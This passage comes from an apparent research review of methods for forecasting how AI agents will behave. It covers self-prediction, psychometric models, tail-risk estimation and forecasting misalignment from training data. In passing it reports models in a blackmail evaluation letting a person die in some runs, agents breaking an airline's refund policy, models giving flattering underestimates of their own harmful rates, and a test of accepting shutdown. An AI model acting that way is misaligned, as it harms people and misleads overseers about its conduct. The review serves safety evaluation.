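A model that predicts its own behaviour correctly may do so only because it knows how AI assistants usually behave. To test this, the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", keeping the items and instructions the same. The general question gave a correlation of +0.28, compared with +0.24 for the question about the model itself. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the personal one, so any advantage of asking about the model itself is probably smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set beforehand.

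The description of the situation also used the word "you", so a model might have imagined itself in the situation even when the question was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by rewriting the description in the third person for the six smaller models. The results for the two questions then differed by only 0.01, whether or not the models saw the items.

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than the model's own answer did. This comparison slightly favours the group, because averaging several forecasts removes some of their random error. A fairer test compares each model's answers, without averaging, with every model's behaviour. If the answers reflected self-knowledge, they should fit the model's own behaviour best. They fitted it only slightly better (+0.27) than they fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25).

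The same thing happened with past results. Each of the six smaller models read its own record and the records of the other five, then predicted rates in conditions left out of the record. The models did no better with their own record (+0.24) than with another's (+0.25). The records helped Claude Sonnet 4 more than they helped the models they described.

In one of these checks, models saw exam questions and predicted the score of a named model. They were right more often about themselves, but this is not clear evidence of self-knowledge, because their predictions about other models also fitted their own scores (+0.28) better than those models' scores (+0.21). A model starts working on a question as it reads it, and if it finds the question hard, it may predict that any model would fail. The predictions therefore contain information about the model making them, but a developer would still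 need to show it the test items rather than just ask about a situation.

The best result in the table, +0.53, comes from averaging what other models did in the same conditions. This requires running those models first, so it does not replace testing. Blandfort and Pawar use the average mainly to estimate how much of a model's behavior is particular to that model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that random error allows, then 1 − (r/c)² estimates the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share would be 0.56. It was about 0.04 for exam knowledge, since models find much the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for the airline agent's policy violations. A model's failure to predict itself is therefore unsurprising on exam knowledge, where it differs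 little from the others, and more informative in the airline case, where the models differ much more.

Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' answers about themselves were 0.02 better than the smaller models', with an interval of −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, those with better exam scores tended to describe themselves more accurately (a correlation of +0.48), but with only twelve entries, this could be chance.

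### Forecasting long episodes

On the agentic evaluations, the model saw only the state at the start of the run, even when it was given the exact items, which Blandfort and Pawar give as a reason for caution. To predict whether it will break the airline's policy, a model has to foresee how a simulated customer will push back over as many as 40 agent steps. A poor forecast may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of predicting long conversations, and not only to the model's lack of self-knowledge.

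This caveat does not explain all the failures. In the blackmail evaluation, the models received the full instructions and every email, but still nearly always predicted rates near 0%. Yet in some conditions, models let a person die in up to 85% of runs.

The airline results matter most for anyone forecasting a refund agent, and no method did well on them. The fifteen correlations for policy violations range from −0.14 to +0.24. Using other models' behaviour, the best method overall, scored −0.09. Each correlation is based on only seven conditions per model, so a useful method could have scored badly by chance. But this study provides no evidence that asking a model about itself or about AI agents helps to predict where an agent will break a written policy.

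Running the model in newly written scenarios, the most expensive method, was generally disappointing at +0.14. The exception was the blackmail evaluation, where it reached +0.56 and beat every other method. That score fell to +0.27 when the model writing the scenarios could see the original items. The new scenarios then copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that had led to the harmful choice, whereas scenarios written from the short description presented the decision directly.

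### The flattering bias

Mentioning the model in the question had one consistent effect, which was to shift the predicted rates in a flattering direction. On the six of nine evaluations that measure something harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. For exam scores, where a high rate is flattering, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points with only a description and 2 points with the exact items. A general habit of giving low numbers would not produce this pattern. The models that forecast their own scores in *OWE-Bench* were also too optimistic.

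The wording of the answers suggests that the gap arises because a model asked "would you" tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give zero, whereas the same model estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In the test of different wordings, 72% of the answers to the personal question were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the general question.

When testing is impossible, the researchers recommend asking about AI agents in general and including the exact items. This removes most of the bias on average: predictions were 2 points too low, compared with 9 points too low when models were asked about themselves. But predictions still missed the measured rate by an average of 24 points with the general question, compared with 23 with the personal one. The general question's errors are more evenly spread above and below the truth, so they cancel out in the average.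 In the test with extra points for wrong answers, models that saw only a description were 31 points too high about AI agents in general and only 2 points too low about themselves. Anyone using the general question to set an expected violation rate can therefore expect large errors in both directions.

Blandfort and Pawar compared the two questions after seeing the final test results, so this comparison is less reliable than those they had planned beforehand. They had correctly predicted in advance that models would not overstate their rates on average in any of the eight evaluations used for tuning.

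### Training a model to predict itself

If models lack knowledge of their own behaviour, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on records of what it had done. They chose a quantity that varies between models, the tendency to answer "yes", measured as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". During training, each model saw a group of example questions and had to state how often it would answer "yes" to questions like these. They then tested the models on kinds of questions left out of the training.

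Training made all four models better at predicting their own gaps. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation rose from +0.46 to +0.93. But training also changed the models' behaviour, and Llama's changed the most, with its gap shifting by 0.27. The researchers conclude that the trained Llama was partly describing how it had behaved before training. A developer would have to measure the behaviour again, train on the new measurements, and hope that the behaviour eventually stops changing. Gemma 4 31B was nearly stable after one round, with a shift of only 0.05.

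The skill did not carry over well to other tests. In the evaluation of demographic bias, Llama's answers about itself improved by 0.22 after training. But the average of other models' behaviour also predicted the trained Llama better, by 0.13, so more than half of the gain came from Llama becoming a more typical model. Gemma's answers improved by 0.41, of which 0.29 was not explained in this way. Predictions from the exact items, which had been the better method before training, did not consistently improve.

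### Stated values and trained introspection

Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies with more hopeful conclusions, in which a model's stated preferences or values predicted its behaviour in particular settings. One is by Slama and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute. Blandfort and Pawar object that this work lacks a baseline that leaves out the model under test. Most assistants claim to value honesty and most are usually honest, so a model's claim can match its behaviour even if it provides no information specific to that model. Against such a baseline, the claim would be useful only if a model that ranked honesty higher than other models did also lied less than they did, or in different situations. Blandfort and Pawar's own question about values reached only +0.09, but this was a single way of asking and does not refute studies that measured values differently.

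The best-known claim for trained self-knowledge comes from Binder and colleagues (2025), who trained models to predict features of their own next response, such as its second word. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models predicted them, which they took as evidence of privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on the same kind of task. Llama then described its own demographic bias more accurately, but the average of other models' predictions of that bias improved correspondingly, so none of the gain was specific to Llama. They suggest that predicting a single response is a different skill from predicting a rate across many situations. A response takes shape inside the model as it reads the prompt, and training can teach the model to report it, but the rate is not present in the model when it reads any one prompt.

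*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which researchers added a separate role, the observer, to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or will do, and it shares the assistant's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses. The researchers first trained the observer on questions about the assistant's upcoming responses and about hidden instructions behind finished ones. They later rewarded it for predicting how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour, and for picking which of several features belonged to the assistant's next response, when the other options were based on four other models' responses. This last task rewards knowledge of one particular model, the kind of knowledge Blandfort and Pawar found missing.

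The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect sycophancy, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour. Its score is the chance that it rates a random case with the behaviour above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The observer scored 0.907 when it answered without reasoning first, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. When the observer reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as a much larger outside model that read the same transcripts.

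Some of the controls in this study resemble Blandfort and Pawar's. The researchers trained two larger models from other families on the same data about Qwen, and these scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Their low scores suggest that sharing the assistant's weights helps, but may overstate the benefit. An outside model with no such training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, so the two trained models may have done badly partly because the training suited them poorly. The researchers also measured the assistant again after training, as Blandfort and Pawar recommend. The observer still scored 0.899, but asking the trained assistant directly now worked almost as well, at 0.892.

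The researchers compared the observer with seven other methods, none of which involved asking what AI assistants in general would do. The tests also use existing transcripts. Recognising that an assistant has just lied is easier than predicting how often it will lie to customers next month, and a high score on the first task does not imply a high score on the second. The observer can already take questions before the assistant replies, so someone could ask it to forecast the violation rate in each refund condition for its own assistant and for AI agents in general, then compare both forecasts with how that assistant and other models behave. If the observer's answers fitted its own assistant clearly better than they fitted the other models, that would be the self-knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar looked for and did not find.

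## Calculating the forecast from earlier runs

The most accurate forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison came from averaging what other models had done in the same conditions. A developer with records of many agents on many tasks can also use statistical methods to separate an agent's ability from a task's difficulty, fill in scores that nobody has measured, and estimate how often a behaviour will occur when no test has yet produced it. In all the tests described below, the researchers already had the outcomes and withheld them from the method. The first group of tests involves predicting individual runs by agents, and the rest involve predicting average scores or single answers.

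### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, the theory of test scores mentioned earlier, treats an agent as an exam candidate and a task as an exam question. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theory's simplest form, in which the chance of success is σ(θ − β), where θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped curve. An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is 1 higher, and 88% of the time when it is 2 higher. A fitting program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of which agents solved which tasks.

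This form can't predict results for an agent or task missing from the table, so Ge and colleagues split ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, which makes the chance of success σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β). They also predict a new task's difficulty from its features. Claude Opus 4.6 rates each task on scales such as how complex the correct solution is and how hard it is to verify, while GPT-5.4 explores the project's files and rates features such as how widely the necessary changes are spread. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, turns the ratings into a difficulty estimate.

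Suppose model A has run only with scaffold X, while model B has run with both X and Y. The fitted abilities are 1.0 for A with X, 0.2 for B with X and 0.7 for B with Y. B's ability is 0.5 higher with Y than with X, so the untested combination of A with Y should have an ability of 1.5. A new task scores 3 out of 5 for solution complexity and 4 out of 5 for verification difficulty. If the regression formula is −2 + 0.5 × complexity + 0.3 × verification, the task's difficulty is −2 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 0.7. The forecast for A with Y is σ(1.5 − 0.7) = 69%, compared with σ(1.0 − 0.7) = 57% for A with X.

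Ge and colleagues tested the method on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), and GSO (making programs run faster). They withheld outcomes in four ways. The table reports AUC for three of them, which is the chance that a random success had a higher predicted probability of success than a random failure (0.5 for guessing). The upper bound comes from fitting abilities and difficulties to all the data, including the outcomes to be predicted. This fit splits ability into model and scaffold for a withheld benchmark, but not for withheld tasks or combinations.

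| Withheld | Benchmark | Baseline | Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Some combinations of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
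| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For new tasks, the baseline is the agent's average success rate on the other tasks. For new combinations, it is the task's average success rate among the other agents. For a new benchmark, it is the model's average success rate on other benchmarks, regardless of scaffold. The method beat the baseline every time. It covered at least 80% of the distance from the baseline to the upper bound for new combinations, but only 30% to 54% for new tasks and less than 40% for new benchmarks.

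In the fourth setting, the researchers withheld individual outcomes at random and compared splitting the ability with using ordinary item response theory, which gives every combination of model and scaffold its own ability. On the two benchmarks with more than one scaffold, splitting the ability lowered the AUC by at most 0.001. This is good evidence that the effects of model and scaffold are additive for these agents.

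New tasks are harder to predict partly because the outcome depends more on the task than on the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasts based only on each task's success rate had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.718 for those based only on each agent's. The ratings for new tasks use the reference solution and the program that checks the answer. A benchmark's designer has this material, but many forecasters won't, such as someone predicting how an agent will handle next month's customers. When the ratings are based only on the problem statement, the AUC on GSO falls from 0.774 to 0.710.

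Running a few tasks is another way to estimate an agent's ability. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs roughly $350 to $500, so Ge and colleagues tried starting from the predicted ability and then running the tasks that would improve the estimate most, which are those the agent has about an even chance of solving. Across 30 withheld combinations, the starting estimate was about as accurate as one from ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction no longer offered any advantage.

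The method has no ability estimate for a new model or scaffold, so it can't forecast the first run of either. Ge and colleagues also left out agents that use several models or don't disclose which one they use. They warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. In the example, if A's developer had trained it to work with X, A might perform worse with Y, even though Y is better for B.

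All these tests measure whether agents succeeded at coding, but the same formula could apply to conduct. Suppose the shop has measured violation rates of 2% with neither pressure, 5% with only the supervisor absent and 8% with only urgency. The formula adds effects on the log-odds scale, where a rate p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). The three rates become −3.89, −2.94 and −2.44, so the supervisor's absence adds 0.95 and urgency adds 1.45. With both pressures, the log-odds are −1.49, which corresponds to a rate of 18%, close to the forecaster's 20%.

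σ(θ − β) also assumes that every agent finds the same conditions hardest. This is roughly true of exam questions, but in Blandfort and Pawar's airline test, different models broke the policy in different conditions. A shared set of difficulties would probably fit such data badly. A forecaster would have to estimate the effects of urgency and supervision separately for each model, which would require many more runs.

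### Filling in missing benchmark scores

Sometimes a developer only needs to know roughly how a model will score on a whole benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These scores cover only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest.

BenchPress converts each score to log-odds. It then gives every model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and every benchmark two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and approximates the converted score by u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The program starts with guesses for the benchmarks' numbers, finds the models' numbers that best fit the known scores, holds those fixed while it improves the benchmarks' numbers, and repeats. It can then calculate any empty cell from the four numbers for its row and column. Ability minus difficulty is a special case, with u₁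 = θ, v₁ = 1, u₂ = 1 and v₂ = −β. In the general version, the order of the benchmarks by difficulty can differ between models.

Among models with scores on the same benchmarks, two factors (two numbers per model) explained over 90% of the variation, and using more than two made predictions of hidden scores worse. The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 percentage points. It fell to 3.93 points with results from five well-chosen benchmarks for each model. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table of scores they used to measure the error.

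Another test was closer to a real forecast. The researchers predicted scores for each of 27 newly released models using only older data and five of the model's own scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the software that runs a benchmark can shift a score by more than 5 points, so these errors are comparable to existing disagreements between public scores. The predictions are good enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but they can't reliably distinguish two models that are 3 points apart.

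The table includes benchmarks for agents as well as exams. BenchPress predicts only a model's average score over a benchmark's tasks, so a model predicted to score 70% might fail any 30% of them. The method also needs some scores for each model and each benchmark, and the researchers dropped benchmarks with fewer than eight scores. Its predictions could be wrong for a model with an unusual mix of strengths, such as one trained heavily for a single kind of task. A new scaffold could also change an agent's score without changing the other scores used to predict it.

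### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to test

A developer may also want to know how often a model will do something that it never did in testing. Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response will show the behaviour. In their main experiments, this is the probability that the model writes one fixed sentence with instructions for making a dangerous substance. They can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to successive words, without needing the model to write the sentence.

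The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, the upper tail of many distributions approaches one of three shapes. If the upper tail of the scores has the Gumbel shape, the expected highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

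Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the highest probability is 6.6% and the tenth highest is 1.1%. Their scores are about −1.0 and −1.5. The tenth highest of 1,000 is roughly what one would expect as the highest of 100, so ten times as many queries raises the top score by 0.5. For 10,000 queries, the line gives a top score of −0.5, or a probability of 19%. For 100,000 queries, it gives 0, or 37%. A developer who had seen nothing above 7% would then expect real use on that scale to include a query that produces the behaviour more than a third of the time. (With all ten scores, the line would not pass exactly through these two points.)

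To test this, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared them with the highest probability in larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The figure was 72% across all the sizes and models they tested.

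The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

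The tail method beat the bell curve by much more when forecasting the share of queries whose probability would exceed a level that few or no test queries had reached. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also forecast what they call misaligned actions, but in these tests the model only chose between two written options, such as accepting or refusing a change that would temporarily shut it down. They varied the standing instructions given to the model and forecast the highest probability of the bad choice. The tail method's average error was 0.05. But when no instructions in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, its error was 0.14, only slightly better than the bell curve's 0.18. A developer would most need a forecast in these cases.

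All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. This assumption fails if an attacker changes tactics after a refusal or a customer uses the agent for something new. Developers can draw test queries from past use, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations with a new model, but new uses will still be missing. Because the line depends on only ten values, the forecast can also change considerably from one test set to another. To apply the method to a refund agent, whose behaviour depends on how a whole conversation unfolds, the forecaster would have to run many episodes for each opening message to estimate its probability of leading to a violation.

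Using one fixed sentence also leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful instructions. Jones and colleagues tried counting harmful answers in repeated samples, but this takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by using importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write as the original counts as one hundredth of an answer.

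With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Overall, the method needed one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling for similar accuracy.

Angell and colleagues' results also show why the choice of test queries matters. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in 8 million to 28%. A test set that leaves out some common wordings could therefore miss the queries that determine the tail.

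Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions matched well, but each original request had 25 rewordings. If the researchers split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, most of those in the 70% were variants of requests already in the 30%. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

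Their method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to conversations with a simulated user. Each episode's weight in the estimate would then be the product of the weights for its turns, so a few episodes could dominate the estimate. This would probably make long conversations much harder to measure.

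### Forecasting from training data

The methods described so far need results from the model itself or from its parts. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) tried to predict how a model would change before anyone had trained it on new data. Each forecast gives the probability that training one model on one set of examples will make one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy, more common.

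To measure the outcome, the researchers trained 17 models on combinations of 32 datasets. Before and after training, they asked the models 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure and sampled 20 answers per question. Each question has four options, exactly one of which shows the failure. The researchers counted a failure as having emerged if the bad answer became significantly more common and the increase was larger than they would expect after training on harmless data. In about 15% of the cases where a failure emerged by this definition after training on potentially harmful data, the rate rose by less than one percentage point.

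Their own method combines four numbers. The first two are how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model gives the bad answer before training. The other two are scores based on the training data. A GPT-5 agent samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report to score how consistently the data push a model towards each failure. The method uses the score for the failure being predicted and the highest score for any failure, because data that cause one failure often cause several.

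A logistic regression turns the four numbers into a probability by applying the S-shaped curve to their weighted sum. When all four are average, the forecast is about 12%. When both scores from the data are one standard deviation above average, it rises to about 48%.

The test used the five strongest models and nine datasets, none of which had been used to fit the regression. This left 426 cases, and the failure emerged in 22% of them.

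| Forecast | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model to be trained predicts its own change | 0.448 |
| Frontier models read examples from the data | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often the failure emerged in earlier runs | 0.713 |
| Frontier models also see how weaker models changed after training on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol sees the four numbers | 0.785 |
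| Regression on the four numbers | 0.801 |

Looking up how common each failure had been gave better forecasts than asking any frontier model directly. But a developer can't use this lookup to tell which of two datasets is safer, because it gives the same answer for both. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within the same failure, the lookup scored exactly 0.500. A regression without the scores from the data reached 0.700 on this comparison, and adding those scores raised it to 0.800, so reading the data helps.

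The regression also gave more accurate probabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol did with the same four numbers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The regression scored 0.134 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant forecast of 22%, which would have scored 0.173.

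Three of the regression's four inputs do not depend on which model the developer plans to train, and the fourth has little weight. The method therefore gives nearly the same forecast for any two models trained on the same data, and would miss a danger that affects only one of them. Chen and colleagues tested it only on supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with 1,000 examples, so there is little evidence that it works for larger datasets or for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

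These forecasts are about single multiple-choice answers, and it is unclear how well they would predict longer conversations. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which examples to remove from ordinary training data. Models trained on the remaining examples usually gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions. But when an automated auditor tested GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

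The method also forecasts only the failures on its list, so it could miss a surprise like the one that followed training on insecure code. Chen and colleagues suggest using the highest data score as a general warning and testing it by leaving some failures out when fitting the regression, but they have not yet done so.

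## Forecasting from an agent's internal states or inferred beliefs

Statistical forecasts mostly start from agents' past behavior. A forecaster with access to an agent's internal computations can also search them for signs of what it will do next, such as a plan or a pattern in its activations. Without that access, the forecaster can try to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, then predict what an agent with those beliefs would do in a new situation.

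### Plans and simulations in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared ways of predicting what agents will do in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a world model, which is a learned imitation of the game. DRC has no world model but plays better when it has more time to compute, which suggests that it plans in some hidden way. IMPALA doesn't appear to plan.

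The researchers trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The network was right about MuZero 40% of the time when given only the current position and move, and 87% of the time when also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately.

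The network also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. Plans helped with this too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so these agents may not have represented the square. Forecasters may have the same problem when predicting something that the agent's training never rewarded or punished.

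Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's activations contained a plan or were just easier to learn from than the raw picture of the level. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later reported that DRC forms plans in Sokoban and that changing these plans inside the network changes its moves.

For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also trained a world model alongside each agent, simulated the agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predicting network. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was an almost exact copy of the game.

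They then made the world model worse by shrinking it, replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing (which the world model could not anticipate), or displaying the player's character up to one step from its true position. Neither method was consistently more robust for predictions about the blue square, but predictions of moves generally lost less accuracy when they came from plans than from simulation. The researchers suggest that an agent can still make and follow a plan when its picture of the future is wrong, but may behave oddly in a faulty simulation because it meets positions it never saw in training. A language-model agent might likewise act differently with an unconvincing simulated customer than with a real one.

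The researchers read plans only from MuZero and Thinker and simulated only DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference between the two methods may come from the agents. In the tests with poor world models, they also trained only one agent of each kind.

### What an observer can learn from behaviour alone

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer who can't see inside an agent can in principle know about its decisions in a new environment. They make several assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model, a set of equations describing how each part of its environment affects the others. The agent is also assumed to be "grounded", meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent, and to always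 choose the decision with the best expected result according to the model. Finally, they assume that the observer knows which result the agent is trying to achieve and has data on what follows from each decision.

The assumption that an agent has a causal model has some theoretical support. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that can handle a wide range of long tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its behaviour. The proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe, and it does not establish how the agent uses the model.

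Even under these assumptions, two agents can behave alike in every test but differently afterwards. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The patients belong to five equally common groups, which nobody can tell apart directly. After testing, the patients start taking another drug that gives everyone normal blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work in each group during testing, and which ones two possible agents, P and Q, expect to work once everyone takes the drug.

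| Group | Blood pressure in tests | Works in tests | P expects with the drug | Q expects with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | High | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | High | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | High | Neither | B | A |

In the tests, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so both agents prescribe B. With the drug, P expects A to work for 20% and B for 80%, and keeps prescribing B. Q expects A to work for 80% and B for 40%, and switches to A. More tests without the drug could not have distinguished the two agents, because they disagree only about how groups 2, 3 and 5 would respond with normal blood pressure, and those groups never had normal blood pressure in the tests.

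The observer can still calculate bounds on an agent's expectations. Patients who already had normal blood pressure make up 40% of the total. B works for all of them and A for half, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B's overall advantage. The other 60% could respond in any way, so B's expected advantage with the drug could be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

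More generally, suppose that a share q of patients already had normal blood pressure, and that B's success rate among them was higher by g. B's lowest possible advantage is then qg − (1 − q). With q = 0.8 and g = 0.5, this is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so any agent that met the assumptions would choose B. Because g can't be more than 1, the observer in this example can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients already had normal blood pressure.

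Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Data from environments where someone has fixed some of the relevant variables narrow the range of possible decisions. If the agent knows only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

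Weaker assumptions make the range wider. If the agent's model may be slightly wrong about the test environment, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, B's lowest possible advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. The agent may also have learned its own idea of health. If that idea agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when the measure counts a patient as healthy, the researchers can guarantee only that the advantage is at least −0.64. If the relationship between the agent's idea and the official measure is unknown, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value.

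Some beliefs are even harder to infer, such as whether the agent thinks a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another sex or race. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is consistent with the agent believing this, so no record could show that the agent considers its decisions unfair. Nor could a record show that the agent considers them even approximately fair.

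These results limit what an observer can be certain of, but they don't show how often forecasts will be wrong, because they allow for every causal model that fits the data, including very contrived ones. A forecaster with medical knowledge might have good reason to think P's model more likely than Q's, and the researchers show that knowing something about the causal structure narrows the range. Still, a developer can't conclude that an agent will behave well with a new tool just because it behaved well in thousands of tests without it, and more tests of the same kind may not help.

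### Inferring a belief from a model's answers

Inferring beliefs works better when the situation stays the same and only the question changes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they answered 16 separate prompts, three about how likely something was and 13 requiring a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient.

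If a model acts on a belief about the patient, a single number, which Smolin and Wilder call z, should largely explain all 16 answers. They assume that the log-odds of answering yes are α + β × log-odds(z), where β is positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. They estimate α and β for each question from one set of cases. For a new case, they infer z from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. For example, if α = 4 and β = 2 for the question about testing, a model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is about 12%. It would recommend the test about 91% of the time when z is 30%, and about 13% of the time when z is 5%.

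For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder claim only that the idea of belief is useful for predicting what capable language models will do, not that this settles whether the models really have beliefs.

The researchers also tested the method on kinds of questions it had not been fitted on. They expressed the same decision rule in three ways: say yes if the probability is above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points or loses one. They fitted the method on two wordings and predicted answers to the third, and did the same with the three areas. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones, which often needed a higher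 probability before accepting a bet.

For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. Blandfort and Pawar found that models are bad at predicting their own behaviour, but Smolin and Wilder asked about the patient instead, and a decision about testing follows closely from the probability of disease.

A model's belief can also change as it reasons. The researchers had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. Predictions were generally better when they used answers that followed the same reasoning rather than different reasoning. In a long episode, a forecast based on the agent's initial beliefs could therefore soon be out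 of date.

Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions. Their method might predict whether a refund agent accepts a customer's claim that a parcel arrived broken, because that depends on how likely the agent thinks the claim is to be true. It would probably be less useful for predicting whether the agent gives in to a customer it knows isn't entitled to a refund.

### Signs that predict without being causes

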